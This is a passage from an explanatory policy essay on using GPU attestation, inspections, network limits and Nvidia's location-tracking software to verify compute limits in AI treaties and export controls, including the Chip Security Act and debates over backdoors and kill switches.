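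In this case the state has 12,000 GPUs, so an inventory that missed one in six would miss the violation. Signatures from declared chips can't reveal the missing ones. The verifier needs manufacturing and sales records to compare with the chips that report, and evidence about chips that don't, such as electricity use, satellite images, inspections or tips from insiders. Attestation makes declared chips easier to count, because each GPU has its own identity and an operator can't present one chip twice.

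In practice, Blackwell also can't produce the records for the declared run. Confidential mode blocks direct network transfers to GPU memory, so 1,250 VMs would have to exchange their data through the CPUs, which is far too slow for a run of this size. In ordinary mode the cluster would run at full speed, but the state's own administrators could alter the software that keeps the records.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey of such mechanisms, also identifies scale as the main limitation. It describes confidential GPUs as unable to handle multi-GPU work, which is out of date for Blackwell. But frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of accelerators, so supporting eight GPUs instead of one still falls far short.

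### Why researchers want to use the chips anyway

The main argument for hardware evidence is that it protects privacy. Without such evidence, a regulator who wants to know how much computing a company used must either accept the company's word or inspect its code and data. Companies resist such inspections, and rival states would probably refuse them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips produce trustworthy measurements of a workload's size or hours of operation without exposing the workload. In the training example, the other state would learn the number of operations but not the model's architecture or data.

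The same paper proposes secure location reporting, which would at first support export controls. It could later support agreements that restrict advanced chips to organisations that follow responsible development standards. Countries and companies would then have an incentive to let others check their chips.

Chips already contain some of the necessary parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification. Its chip-based mechanisms strictly require only secure boot that is at least tamper-evident, meaning that nobody could disable it unnoticed. Confidential computing and tamper-proof hardware would help but aren't essential. Blackwell has secure boot, but nobody has shown publicly whether it would be tamper-evident against a state that owns the chips and can take them apart.

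Verification can work by detecting cheating, which is easier than preventing it. A treaty partner that detects cheating early enough can respond before the training run finishes, whereas detecting the theft of a model's weights doesn't recover them. Hardware too weak to protect a valuable model from a state might therefore still be useful for monitoring that state, if the monitoring is fast enough. The example cluster needs at least 74 days to reach the limit, so it could reach at most about 41% of the limit between monthly inspections.

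### A voluntary setting on the other side's machine

The operator decides whether to use confidential mode at all, which is the most obvious objection to relying on it for verification. In ordinary mode, a GPU trains models faster and leaves no trustworthy record of its work. An agreement could treat failure to report as a violation, so that the operator has to account for every registered chip that stops reporting, whether it is broken, switched off or in storage. This would work only for registered chips. Nvidia could in theory release firmware that blocks ordinary mode, but this would come close to the remote control over chips that Nvidia and China both say they oppose.

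Physical possession is a more serious problem, because the organisation under inspection can attack its own servers in private for months. One response is for inspectors to seal each server, or a whole rack, in a tamper-evident enclosure that shows visible damage if someone opens it. They can also add cameras. TEE.fail required a probe on the server's memory connection, so a seal on the case addresses that attack.

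Inspectors would have to supervise every repair that requires opening a sealed server, or about 24 openings a week if each of the cluster's 1,250 servers needed one repair a year. The state could also extract a processor's attestation key before inspectors apply the seals. To prevent that, the two sides could buy the processors together and assign them to servers at random, and the verifier could reject evidence from any other processor.

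Network monitoring doesn't rely on the GPUs' evidence. Inspectors could divide the cluster into groups of 100 servers, or 800 GPUs, and restrict traffic between groups. Even at the full measured speed, one group could perform only about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so no group could exceed the compute limit alone.

When serving a model, a group sends out little more than text, about 1 MB per second if each eight-GPU server produces 10 KB per second, as in the earlier example. Training across groups requires sending far more data. For the 500-billion-parameter model, one exchange of updates at two bytes per parameter is 1 TB. If the inspectors allow 10 MB per second, ten times what the group needs for text, one exchange takes 28 hours. Conventional training makes such an exchange every few seconds or minutes.

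Developers can get around part of this restriction by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. Reinforcement learning is even harder to prevent, because much of its computing goes into generating answers, which could leave the group as ordinary-looking text. Traffic limits therefore work better against conventional pretraining than against training in general.

Inspectors can also visit the site, count the GPUs and compare their serial numbers with the register. They could pick a short stretch of the recorded training at random, repeat it on their own hardware and compare the resulting weights. Small numerical differences between machines complicate that comparison. The state would also have to let the inspectors handle some of its data, or the repeat would have to run in an enclosure that both sides trust. Neither inspections nor traffic limits depend on Blackwell's confidential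 mode, so both would remain useful if that mode had a flaw.

### Nvidia's control of the root of trust

GPU attestation always depends on trusting Nvidia, because malicious firmware with a valid Nvidia signature could report false evidence. A European regulator might accept that risk, but China would be relying on an American company that the US government can pressure. It would have to worry that the evidence was false, and that Nvidia might make genuine chips fail attestation by revoking their certificates.

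Independent verifiers reduce a regulator's reliance on Nvidia but don't remove it. Even the local verifier that Intel offers gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia, so a regulator that uses it still has to trust Nvidia's definition of a genuine chip.

Treaty partners could reduce this dependence further by keeping their own copies of the approved reference values and agreeing in advance on how to handle revocations. They would also need to inspect the firmware's closed source code and confirm that it compiles to the version on the chips. A separate measuring device on each server, built by both sides, could check the GPU's reports against power use or network traffic, so that cheating would take more than a false report from the GPU.

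A treaty would have to cover other companies' chips too. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Huawei, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore have also built or announced forms of confidential computing. If each state attests with its own country's chips, the United States would have as little reason to trust Huawei's signatures as China has to trust Nvidia's. This mutual distrust could make both sides more willing to open their firmware to joint review.

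*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing the Confidential Computing Consortium, also notes that the cryptography in these chips is partly fixed in hardware, so the owner may have to replace the chips if researchers later break one of the methods. An arms-control treaty can last for decades, much longer than a generation of GPUs, so the parties would have to agree on how to move to new hardware before evidence from the old chips becomes worthless.

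### Nvidia's location software

The first product to use these features for something like governance is optional Nvidia software that could indicate which country a chip is in. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built the software and demonstrated it privately. It would draw on the GPUs' confidential computing capabilities, according to The Standard's version of the story, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The Decoder explains that the software, which doesn't use GPS, measures the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers, so it is about as accurate as other ways of locating a computer over the internet.

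Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away, but not nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. The operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make a distant chip seem close.

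The calculation depends on the right chip sending the reply. If the GPU doesn't sign the server's challenge with its own key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. Attestation can supply that signature. The time the GPU takes to sign counts towards the delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty, so slow signing can make the test useless even if nobody is cheating.

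Nvidia has since released Fleet Intelligence, a service that monitors GPUs through an agent, a small program on each server that reports their power use, temperature, workload and errors. The service uses GPU attestation on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Nvidia says its remote attestation service checks each GPU daily or on demand. On Hopper, Fleet Intelligence works without attestation.

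That check doesn't cover location, and Nvidia's description of the released service doesn't explain how it establishes where the chip is. The service groups servers into "compute zones", which can represent physical sites. Nvidia tells operators to enter the zone themselves when they enrol a server, so somebody still has to check it. Tom's Hardware bases its conclusion that the software can detect location on these zones. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, operators can also download the service's inventory as a spreadsheet, which is easy to edit. A regulator should get the data directly from the service and ask Nvidia whether each location is based on a timing measurement.

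Nvidia's installation guide limits Fleet Intelligence's attestation to systems outside confidential mode. A regulator who wants both a chip's location and proof of its workload would therefore have to combine Fleet Intelligence's method with the separate attestation of a confidential VM. Nvidia doesn't document a product that does both.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show what a chip computes or for whom, so a chip could pass every check while someone in another country uses it remotely. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

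### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress would make location verification a legal requirement for exported AI chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and the text has gone through several versions. Under the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July of that year, an exporter could satisfy the requirement in several ways:

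- regular on-site audits or inventories
- regular certification by a US-based company that keeps secure control of the chips
- timed signals, or pings, to a trusted server
- other methods that the Commerce Secretary approves.

Only the pings would require anything of the chip. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) gives the Secretary one year after enactment to require location verification, using technology feasible on the day of enactment, before anyone exports a covered chip or transfers it within a foreign country. A June 2026 amendment by Huizenga (2026) starts with an official assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for the industry to adopt them. The assessment goes beyond location and covers whether the mechanisms can detect illegal diversion of a chip or illegal access to it.

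The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia had already demonstrated a similar tool.

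The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. According to *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a July 2026 news report on the Republican senator's website, the Senate's version would include the Act and two related bills. By mid-October, the full House had passed its own defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

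The Act was still not law on 3 December 2026, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) listed location trackers among the measures Congress was considering and might add to the defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. That is one campaigner's estimate for a group of bills, not for this Act alone.

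### Nvidia's compliance programme

On 30 November 2026, while Congress was investigating the smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China, the company announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency.

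The requirement removes one of the tool's main weaknesses for these customers. Nvidia presented the service in 2025 as opt-in and customer-installed, and a smuggler has no reason to opt in. At that time the company would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, out of the millions that Nvidia has sold. In the announcement, Nvidia doesn't say how it will treat a neocloud that stops reporting, or whether the rule applies to chips that customers already own. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after shipment, which doesn't depend on software. It says it is applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide. It has also created the post of chief compliance officer and a national security team, both reporting to the chief executive.

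Smuggled chips mostly fall outside these measures. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled. Whoever receives such a computer won't install the agent, so Fleet Intelligence can help only if Nvidia or the government knows which chips should be reporting and asks about the ones that aren't. The programme could supply part of the chip inventory that a training limit would need, but Nvidia would maintain that inventory while profiting from selling the chips.

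### Backdoors and kill switches

*The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes Nvidia's public position: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia stresses that Fleet Intelligence only observes. The agent can't change the server's configuration, and customers can read its source code to see what it sends.

China's government has treated location tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A check that Washington regards as modest can look like surveillance to the country where the chips run, and China would raise the same concern in a treaty about any scheme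 that sends data to an American company.

Unlike a location ping, which reports on a chip, a kill switch would disable it. A clause of the Chip Security Act, quoted by the Action Fund, bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Under that wording, the government couldn't use the Act to demand a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. The Action Fund, which supports the Act, describes it more broadly as forbidding kill switches.

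Current attestation doesn't let a foreign verifier turn off a GPU. In ordinary mode, a GPU that fails attestation keeps running. In confidential mode, the GPU waits for approval, but according to Nvidia that approval comes from the user or the software managing the server, not from the attestation service. A verifier that rejects the result can still withhold a secret or report a violation.

Nvidia's power over firmware is a more reasonable concern. Because the firmware is closed, outsiders can't rule out a hidden function or prove that one exists. Customers in China have to trust Nvidia's denial, just as a treaty partner would have to trust the GPU's measurements. Letting both sides inspect the firmware would help with both problems.
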